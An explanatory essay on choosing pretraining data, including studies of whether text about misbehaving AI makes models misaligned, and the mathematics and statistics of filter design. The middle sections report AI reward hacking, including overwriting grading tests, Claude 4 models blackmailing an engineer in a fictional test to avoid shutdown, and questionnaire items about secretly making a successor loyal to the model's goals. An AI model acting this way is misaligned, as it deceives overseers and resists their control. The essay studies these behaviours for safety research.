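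Rewriting is worthwhile mainly for pages with facts that the model would otherwise miss, such as the history of lynching. Someone should compare a sample of the rewritten pages with the originals. An open-weight developer can use any of these methods to make the model better behaved by default, but shouldn't count on them to stop misuse, since users can retrain the model and change how it generates text.

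Whatever the developer chooses, they should compare models after post-training, because the 4chan model looked worse before post-training but better after it. The tests should measure both how much abuse the model produces and how well it recognises abuse, and they should use a different classifier from the one that filtered the data. If the developer removes anything, the removal rate for each dialect is worth checking before training, when a mistake is still easy to fix.

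## Filtering text about misbehaving AI

Novels, films and research papers describe AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A language model trained on this text may learn to behave like those systems, because developers later tell it that it is an AI. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by lying to them. If the hypothesis is right, removing such text could make models safer.

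### How a description could change behaviour

The proposed mechanism is out-of-context reasoning, in which facts from training affect what a model does even though the prompt doesn't mention them. For example, if the training text says that an assistant called Juniper always answers in French, a model told only that it is Juniper might answer in French.

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on documents about reward hacking, which means earning a high score by violating the intent of a task, makes the model do it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one set of documents about a fictional Claude that often reward hacks and another about a Claude that never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but gave no examples of it. In the largest of a series of models, training on the first set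 raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5%. A few smaller models did not change as expected. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program, but some weaker effects remained.

A simple model of the hypothesis treats the assistant as one of many AI characters in the training text. The probability of a harmful action $a$ is then

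$$P(a\mid\text{AI})=\sum_k P(k\mid\text{AI})\,P(a\mid k),$$

where $k$ runs over the kinds of character. Suppose that 30 of 100 AI characters are treacherous, and that these lie 90% of the time and the others 5%. A model that imitated characters in proportion to their numbers would lie about 31% of the time. Removing 20 treacherous characters leaves 10 in 80, and adding 140 trustworthy ones instead gives 30 in 240. Both shares are 12.5%, so either change would cut lying to about 16%. A developer could therefore try adding good examples instead of filtering out bad ones.

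### Training with and without text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared the two approaches. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model got the unfiltered data, and another got data filtered with a word list to remove most text about AI. Two more got the unfiltered data plus model-written documents, which made up about 1% of the data. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

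The word list removes a page if it mentions a fictional AI such as HAL 9000, an AI company, or a technical term such as "large language model" even once. It also removes pages that combine a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". Tice and colleagues aimed to catch all 230 examples of machines in conflict with people in a set they had hand-labelled, while removing less than a tenth of the training data. The list removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which they replaced by repeating some of the remaining text.

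The researchers who compiled the keyword list prioritised recall over precision and consider the list unsuitable for production models. It includes "transformer", the name of a type of neural network, so it would presumably also remove pages about electrical transformers. More importantly, it removes neutral and favourable text about AI. The comparison therefore measures the effect of removing nearly all discussion of AI, not just stories about misbehaviour.

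To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues told the models that they were AI systems and asked them 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. Each question appeared in four formats, with the options in both orders.

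The added documents retell the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, but not those in the 1,503 based on a textbook. The textbook questions are therefore a fairer test of whether the effect generalises. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, except in the last column, which gives the average score on seven general tests after post-training.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training | General ability |
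|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 49 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 48 |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 51 | 40 | 27 | 46 |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 | 13 | 45 |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AI | 4 | 4 | 16 | 47 |

Before post-training, filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Adding good examples lowered it by 36 and 34 points.

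The effect of filtering is hard to interpret because guessing gives a rate of 50%, close to the unfiltered model's 45%. If a share $g$ of the answers are guesses and the model makes the misaligned choice in a share $m$ of the others, the measured rate is

$$\frac{g}{2}+(1-g)\,m.$$

With $m$ at 20%, the rate is 45% if the model guesses 83% of the time and 31% if it guesses 37% of the time. So the filtered model may simply have guessed less. The unfiltered model was also the most likely to choose an option because of its position.

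When Tice and colleagues added the bad examples at the end of training, as half of an extra billion tokens, the rate rose to 74% on the article questions and 68% on the textbook questions. Guessing can't explain these rates, so they are good evidence that descriptions of AI can change a model's answers. But text about AI misbehaving makes up a far smaller share of the web.

### What survived post-training

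All the models then got the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Filtering's advantage on the article questions shrank from 14 points to 4, or to between 6 and 10 when the prompt also described what kind of assistant the model was. Models given good examples kept a 22-point advantage. For models that saw good examples throughout training, adding filtering made the final rate between 2 points worse and 3 points better, depending on the prompt.

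The model with bad examples throughout training ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered model, a result the formula for AI characters does not predict. Tice and colleagues compare this to the finding that some toxic pretraining text can make toxicity easier to reduce later. But when they added the bad examples only in midtraining or afterwards, the post-trained models had misalignment rates of 45 to 46%, higher than the unfiltered model's.

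Further fine-tuning on 730 million tokens of harmless coding and multiple-choice tasks hardly changed the rates. An early draft reported that such training partly undid the post-training, but the researchers withdrew that claim after a longer test. Neither filtering nor good examples protected against harmful fine-tuning. After training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four main models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

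The average score on general tests fell by one point with filtering and by two to four with good examples. The model with good examples throughout training had the largest falls, 11 points each on easy science questions and physical common sense. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Their error bars for misalignment cover only the variation between prompts.

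### Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of good examples, another on as many tokens of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then got reasoning training but no safety training.

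On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the model trained with good examples and the one trained with bad examples did about equally well. The good examples worked better on a blackmail test, and the bad ones on a test of concern for human well-being. Both models did at least as well as the one trained with neither. On agentic tasks, the average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment failures of either kind may help a model learn good behaviour later. The result is evidence against adding these particular documents, but it is weaker evidence about filtering, because the researchers did not remove any data.

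Anthropic got better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They think safety training had hardly covered tasks involving tool use, so the models fell back on expectations about AI from pretraining, most likely learned from science fiction. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company mostly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

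Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. When they used a large set of these documents, the models' blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that models that started out better aligned remained so throughout reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

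These experiments are stronger evidence for adding good examples than for the explanation. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model without the science fiction, and good stories could help even if the bad ones had done no harm. Tice and colleagues also tried stories about good AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, but these were much less effective than documents about the situations in their questions. Their models may have been too small to apply a story's lessons to a different kind of situation.

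Other results are also mixed. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on earlier training documents about how each should behave. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews several such studies and finds mixed evidence that the effects last through post-training. In one of those studies, the benefits were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure. Turner himself told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment is still "pretty hypothetical" (*Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*).

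### Arguments over removing the text

Some developers have nevertheless considered filtering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues suggested removing research papers that describe effective strategies for AI misbehaviour and documents that encourage it. They thought this might make models less able and less inclined to misbehave. Some researchers also propose removing text on how AI systems are overseen.

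Critics reply that a model may need the concept of misalignment to avoid it. Reinforcement learning sometimes rewards cheating by accident, and a model that has never read about cheating may be worse at recognising it. Before post-training, the filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* gave more manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic answers on a personality test than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor understanding of how an AI should behave, which moved its answers closer to chance.

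But the concept doesn't have to come from the web. Before post-training, the model trained on filtered data and good examples had the lowest misalignment rates in the table, and many of its added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it. The reflections that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* adds to ordinary documents could also supply the concept, since they follow a constitution and teach the model what the assistant values.

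Another objection is that post-training matters so much more than filtering that filtering is hardly worthwhile. OpenAI's results and the shrinking advantage of filtering support this. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation partly answers the objection, because a developer can't cover every situation in post-training, and what the model learned in pretraining may determine how it acts in the situations left out. If so, filtering should have the largest effect in situations unlike those in post-training, and a fair test would measure its effect in those situations.

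It is also unclear whether answers to a questionnaire predict actions. In OpenAI's test, the models differed on the questionnaire but not, on average, when they acted as agents. Tice and colleagues concede that their questions are simple, but their models were not capable enough for realistic agent tasks. They found that models made misaligned by fine-tuning on bad advice chose the misaligned action more often, so the questionnaire can detect severe misalignment. This doesn't show that a gap of a few points between two ordinary models matters.

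Even if the filter worked, a model that had read little about reward hacking or deception would be a poor assistant to researchers who study them and a poor adviser to policymakers on the risks of AI. A developer could train a separate copy on the removed text for these users, as O'Brien suggested for biologists. But that copy might learn the behaviour the filter was meant to prevent, and researchers would be using it for AI safety work. Adding examples of AI behaving well, instead of removing text, avoids this problem. Tice and colleagues still think it may help to remove especially harmful examples as well.

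A filter that judges each document separately may also miss what a model learns from many documents together. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in mid-2026, the researcher Owain Evans discussed a model trained on individually harmless facts about a person's tastes, such as a favourite composer. The model inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him.

### How well the evidence justifies this filter

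The word list removes pages that share vocabulary with text about AI, regardless of how they affect the model. The case for removing these pages rests on an ablation by Tice and colleagues. They did one training run for each dataset, and the unfiltered model did little better than guessing on their measure.

Nobody has derived such a filter from a stated objective. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) comes closest to estimating the effect of the data in advance, but it does so for fine-tuning, not pretraining. An AI reads a dataset and predicts how likely training on it is to cause each kind of misalignment. The method flagged problematic examples that a classifier built on a frontier model had missed. Removing them usually improved the trained models' alignment on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear. For pretraining, the only evidence for the filter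 is still the one ablation, in which adding good examples to unfiltered text worked much better than filtering.

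## What a mathematically grounded selection rule would have to show

A derivation can't prove its own assumptions, so a developer who calls a filter mathematically grounded needs to test it as well as derive it.

### Eight tests

1. The developer names the target in advance. With enough benchmarks to choose from, almost any filter improves something. The developer can publish the target loss, the threshold and the smallest worthwhile effect before training, much as Thrush and colleagues published the plan for their larger experiments.
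2. The score predicts the effect of removal. A score can describe a document accurately and still be wrong about what a model learns from it. The developer draws a few dozen groups of documents, predicts how the target loss would change without each group, retrains without each one, and compares. The groups have to be large, because removing one page from billions changes the loss far less than repeating the run with a different random seed does.
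3. The prediction holds for sets. The effects of single documents don't add up, and a filter usually removes a large part of the pool. The groups should therefore range from a thousandth of the pool to half of it, and some should consist of near-copies, for which adding up scores is most likely to fail.
4. The result transfers to larger models and survives post-training. Few developers can afford to test a filter at full size. They can predict its effect on a model ten times larger than their test models, then train that model with and without the filter and compare the two after identical post-training.
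5. The developer limits missed data and lost abilities. This takes checks on random samples of both kept and removed documents. It also takes tests of the abilities most at risk, such as clinical virology for a biosecurity filter.
6. The evaluation played no part in the selection. Otherwise the developer may only be measuring how well the filter fits the test. Leaked questions are a related risk, though *Gaperon* reports that its own quality classifier did not noticeably favour them, unlike the one from *DataComp-LM*. The developer can hold back several benchmarks, or a whole area of biology, until the filter is final.
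7. The rule beats no filter and random removal at equal compute. Random removal shows whether the choice of documents matters or only the amount. The two baselines are the same when the pool exceeds the training budget, because a developer who trains on part of an unfiltered pool picks that part at random. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* argues that the total should include the compute spent on finding the rule, and that the baselines should get the same budget.
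8. A safety claim holds in the worst case. An attacker will look for the subject that the filter handled worst, so testers have to report the worst subject and the strongest attack as well as the average.

### A score that failed on removal

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens and estimated each document's influence on toxic output. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but worsened perplexity by 21% and LAMBADA results by 13%.

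The document scores hadn't separated toxic passages from common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then scored tokens in context and suppressed the worst ones during pretraining, which cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters. But the larger models trained on the same text, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works on new text. It also doesn't show that the method beats a simple token classifier when the compute used for scoring is included.

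### Missed documents and the worst case

Suppose a developer reads 3,000 random documents that a safety filter kept and finds nothing harmful. If a share $p$ of the kept documents were harmful, the probability of finding none would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which drops to 5% at $p=0.1\%$. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the kept documents are harmful. In a pool of 9.7 billion documents, like the one for Olmo 3, that could still be 9.7 million harmful documents.

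Checking documents just below the threshold would find more misses for the same effort, but it gives no limit on the misses in the rest of the pool. Some proofs assume a limit on the filter's errors. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) defines two error rates for its filter, $\alpha$ for good tokens that it removes and $\beta$ for bad tokens that it keeps. The paper assumes that $\alpha+\beta<1$, which means only that the filter keeps a larger share of the good tokens than of the bad ones. This form of the assumption is useful because a developer can measure both rates.

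A worst-case claim asks for much more. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set of dangerous tasks, $\mathcal{A}$ the attacks that an adversary can afford, including retraining and search tools, and $U(a,q)$ the chance that attack $a$ gets useful help with task $q$. The developer has to show that

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A},\,q\in\mathcal{Q}}U(a,q)\le\kappa$$

for some acceptable level $\kappa$. Every attack that a tester tries gives a lower bound on the maximum, so experiments can refute the claim but never establish it. A proof would need an upper bound on what any affordable attack can recover. None of the theorems discussed here provides one.

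### One result in detail

Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, come closest to deriving a filter from an objective. They ask which examples to keep in order to train an accurate model, given a scoring model that can guess each example's label. When training weights all kept examples equally, they prove that the best rule is to score each example and keep those on one side of a threshold.

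The result is easiest to state for a model with one parameter. Let $\theta_*$ be the best value of that parameter. For an example $x$, let $h(x)$ be the expected curvature of its loss at $\theta_*$, which measures how much the example reveals about the parameter, and let $g(x)$ be its expected squared gradient there, which measures noise. A selection rule keeps $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and keeps a share $\gamma=\mathbb{E}[\pi]$ overall. As the number of examples $N$ grows, the expected squared error of the trained parameter approaches

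$$\frac1N\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,\pi]}{(\mathbb{E}[h\,\pi])^2}.$$

For a given $\gamma$, the rule that minimises this error keeps every example whose score is above some threshold and drops every example below it, where the score is

$$Z(x)=2\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,\pi]}{\mathbb{E}[h\,\pi]}\,h(x)-g(x).$$

The proof uses an exchange argument. If the rule keeps $x$ slightly more often, the numerator of the error grows in proportion to $g(x)$ and the term inside the square grows in proportion to $h(x)$. Differentiating shows that the error falls at a rate proportional to $Z(x)$. Suppose a rule drops one example and keeps another with a lower score. Shifting a little probability from the kept example to the dropped one would leave $\gamma$ unchanged and reduce the error, so the rule is not optimal. The same argument works with many parameters, where $g$ and $h$ become matrices.

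For example, suppose we measure one quantity $N$ times, and the noise variance is 1 for 90% of the measurements and 10 for the rest. Every measurement has $h=1$. Keeping all of them gives an error of $1.9/N$. Dropping the noisy tenth gives $0.9/(0.9^2N)$, or about $1.11/N$, which is 42% lower. The scores on the full data are 2.8 for a good measurement and −6.2 for a noisy one. Kolossov and colleagues proved that whenever some examples have negative scores on the full data, some selected subset gives a lower error than the full set.

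Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its variance gives an error of $1.10/N$, slightly lower than deleting the noisy measurements does. In this theory, extra data never increases the error when the best weights are used. Filtering helps here because ordinary training gives noisy examples too much weight.

The score also depends on $\pi$, so the best ranking changes with the share the developer keeps. Classifier filters and most influence methods rank documents once and then change only the cutoff. In one constructed regression problem, a standard influence-based scheme, which also reweights the examples it keeps, had over 30 times the error of the best unweighted rule.

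### When the scoring model is wrong

The one-parameter result assumes that the scoring model gives the true label probabilities. Kolossov and colleagues also studied a scoring model that is only roughly right, and proved that the developer should then select data as if the labels followed the worst distribution still consistent with the scoring model's output.

Suppose the scorer estimates the probability of a positive label at 2% in one group of examples and 30% in another, and each estimate could be off by 2 percentage points. If we trust the estimates fully, we take 3.3 times as many examples from the second group as from the first. The worst-case rule uses 4% and 32% instead, which lowers the ratio to 2.4. It keeps more of the examples whose labels seem nearly certain, in case the scorer is wrong about them.

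A better scoring model did not always select better data. In a test on about 34,000 images, a scorer trained on 1,472 images selected data about as well as one trained on 14,720. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier was also not the best safety filter.

These theorems cover settings very different from pretraining. The threshold result assumes a fixed number of parameters, an amount of data that grows without limit, and a single best setting of the parameters. When Kolossov and colleagues let the number of parameters grow with the data, preferring hard examples was sometimes a mistake. The threshold result also assumes that filtering does not change the best parameters, so it does not apply to safety filters, which are meant to produce a model that does worse on part of the original data. The worst-case analysis covers uncertainty about labels but not an attacker.

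### When theory favours less data

Sorscher and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, studied data pruning for the perceptron, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Error usually falls as a power of the amount of data, so each halving of the error requires multiplying the data by the same factor. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), they calculated that pruning could beat this and approach an exponential fall, given a good enough score for choosing examples. They used the replica method from statistical physics, which gives precise predictions but not rigorous proofs. The labels in their analysis contained no errors.

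The condition that the score be good matters. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking by score is generally unsuitable when 30% or less of the data is kept, because most of the methods it considers then do worse than random removal. Li and colleagues' text classifier works well when it keeps 10%, so ranking doesn't fail at that level for every score.

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, allow for wrong labels and derive the exact test error of a linear classifier on normally distributed inputs, in the limit where the numbers of examples and dimensions grow together. When data is abundant and the filter is nearly perfect, keeping the hard examples near the class boundary works best if the training labels are also nearly perfect, while keeping the easy ones works best if the labels are poor.

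They then compared small and large datasets, each with good and poor labels. Keeping all the data worked best in three of the four cases, and heavy pruning worked best only when the dataset was large and the labels were good. The theorem on hard and easy examples also requires a filter whose error approaches zero, but the best token classifier in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* was wrong on 11% of tokens.

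Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to explain a puzzle in fine-tuning for mathematics. On a competition test, a model trained on 1,000 examples selected from a set of 59,000 scored 56.7%, while one trained on the full set scored 53.3%. On the hardest questions, however, scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that, before fine-tuning, the model was already good at typical questions but poor at the hardest ones. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known, and the datasets differed in more than size.

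Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, consider whether to clean labels at all. $m$ people label each example, and the developer trains either on all the labels or on the majority vote. If the model correctly describes how people label, the variance of the learned boundary falls like $1/m$ with all the labels but only like $1/\sqrt m$ with the vote. With 100 labellers, the variance falls roughly a hundredfold with all the labels and tenfold with the vote. If the model describes the labelling wrongly, adding labellers hardly helps when training on all the labels, while training on the vote still improves like $1/\sqrt m$.

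So cleaning helps when a model can't represent the noise in its data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* cites Cheng and colleagues' theorem as consistent with its finding that large models do better on unfiltered text. The paper's low-rank model also partly explains that finding. But the theorem assumes that all labellers share one underlying linear rule, and it is about combining labels, not deleting documents. It applies most directly to the ratings that developers use to train quality classifiers.

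### Measuring structure without a target

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure the value of data without naming a task. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to a dataset $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\Bigl\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2\tfrac{1}{P(X)}\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

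The program's length in bits, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. The second term measures what remains unpredictable to that learner. A file of random passwords is long and unpredictable but has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it as well as any longer one.

They proved that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity either, because no fast learner can find the pattern, even though a short program produces the output. They also proved that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), some datasets have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. This guarantee is weak, because doubling the length raises the lower bound by only a constant number of bits.

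Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training runs. The simpler of their two methods uses the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. If the loss at five evenly spaced points is 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the gaps above the final loss add up to 10. Random text gives an area near 0 because the loss stays flat. Endlessly repeated text also gives a small area because the loss drops almost immediately.

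Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee good results on any particular task. In one experiment, they trained models on chess games with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Placing it first raised epiplexity and made the models better at evaluating positions, but not at solving chess puzzles.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) were the first to select data directly by epiplexity, in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on each of five kinds of text and found that epiplexity correlated with average benchmark accuracy (r = 0.88). With only five points, the usual 95% confidence interval for this correlation is about 0 to 0.99. They also found that training only on the Pile's web text, its largest part, beat a leading selection method, so a new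 rule has to be compared with very simple choices too.

Other evidence suggests that epiplexity is better at separating broad kinds of data than at separating similar candidates. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) pretrained small models on the output of different computer programs. Programs with higher epiplexity tended to give lower perplexity on ordinary text later (rank correlation −0.64). But in two of three searches for a better program, the final program gave better results than an earlier candidate with higher epiplexity. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) examines the same weakness, that a score for total structure can rank a dataset above one that is better for the task.

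Epiplexity can't define a safety filter, because a manual on toxins may have as much learnable structure as one on vaccines. Its advantage for quality filters is that a developer can compute it without a benchmark.

### How large a test has to be

Suppose that a safety filter lowers accuracy on 1,200 dangerous-knowledge questions from 34% to 31%. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

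$$\sqrt{\frac{0.34\times0.66}{1200}+\frac{0.31\times0.69}{1200}}\approx0.019,$$

or 1.9 percentage points. The fall of 3 points is only about 1.6 standard errors, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 6.7 points to a rise of 0.7. This is weak evidence that the filter did anything.

A paired comparison uses the fact that both models answered the same questions. Only questions on which they differ affect the result. Let $b$ be the share that only the unfiltered model gets right and $c$ the share that only the filtered model gets right. The standard error is then

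$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Independent models would differ on about 44% of the questions, but similar models differ on far fewer. If only the unfiltered model is right on 96 questions and only the filtered model is right on 60, the fall is still 3 points but the standard error drops to 1.0. The same two scores are then fairly strong evidence of a real fall, so developers should publish each model's answers to each question as well as the totals.

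Pairing doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Suppose true accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one run of each kind, the total standard error rises to about 1.8 points, and the evidence is weak again. With five runs of each, the standard error is about 1.2 points, and more runs would help little because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

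Su and colleagues trained each of their models three times, so their comparison with the leading selection method can be checked against the variation between runs. At 124 million parameters, their method scored 39.5% and the leading method scored 39.4%. The standard error of the difference was about 0.2 points, so the gap could easily be noise. At 1.3 billion parameters, the scores were 43.3% and 42.8%, with a standard error of about 0.13 points. That gap is probably real, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

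Worst-case claims need larger tests. If the 1,200 questions cover 12 subjects equally, each subject has 100 questions and a paired standard error of about 3.6 points. With an error that large, the test might not show that a filter had no effect on accuracy in one subject.

### How each family does

The table gives an assessment of the published evidence for each family of methods. "Target matching" covers DSIR, BETR and the rule based on public models' losses. "Influence" includes datamodels and selection during training.

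| Test | Hand-written rules | Quality classifiers | Target matching | Influence | Epiplexity | Safety classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target named in advance | no | partly | yes | yes | no, by design | yes |
| Score predicts effect of removal | no | no | no | partly, mostly in fine-tuning | no | no |
| Prediction holds for sets | no | no | no | partly | no | no |
| Larger models and post-training | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
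| Limits on missed data and lost abilities | no | partly, for labels only | measured, no limit | no | no | measured, no limit |
| Evaluation not used for selection | mostly no | partly | partly | partly | yes | mostly no |
| Beats no filter and random removal | at low compute | at low compute | at low compute | at low compute | narrowly, at low compute | random control missing |
| Holds in the worst case | no safety claim | no safety claim | no safety claim | not shown | no safety claim | no |

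Influence methods have the best evidence that their scores predict the effect of removing data, but most of that evidence comes from fine-tuning and from removing at most a fifth of the data. Wang and colleagues hold parts of the optimiser fixed while scoring, so even their one-step prediction is approximate. Quality classifiers have little such evidence and failed the test that Nait Saada and colleagues proposed, but filtering with them still produces good models at ordinary budgets.

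### The case for relying on ablations

Many developers would object that a well-run ablation is enough justification. It measures what they care about on a real model, without assumptions about gradients or additive effects. Derived rules need ablations anyway and have rarely beaten a tuned classifier. Even *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, which argues for influence-based criteria, accepts that direct ablations and simpler selection methods may be enough to decide what to filter. By its own standard, its position fails if influence-based criteria don't beat those methods on new text at equal total compute.

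The objection is largely right for quality filters. A developer who compares models near full size, with repeated runs and held-out benchmarks, doesn't need to know why the filter works. For that developer, a derivation is useful only if it leads to a better filter.

Theory can help by suggesting something that nobody would otherwise have tried. A developer who tests ten thresholds on one fixed ranking will never discover that the ranking should change with the share of data kept, as it does in Kolossov and colleagues' theorem. Theory also matters more when the full-size experiment is too expensive to run. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* calls large-scale filter ablation "heuristic and expensive", and a single small ablation would have missed that its filters stop helping at high compute. Predicting where the advantage ends requires a model of how the effect changes with scale, even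 if it is only a fitted curve.

An ablation of a safety filter shows how much capability the model lost only on the questions and attacks that were tested. No existing derivation covers the untested ones. A developer can report the strongest attack found so far and the resources it required, but this gives only a lower bound on the danger and doesn't guarantee safety.
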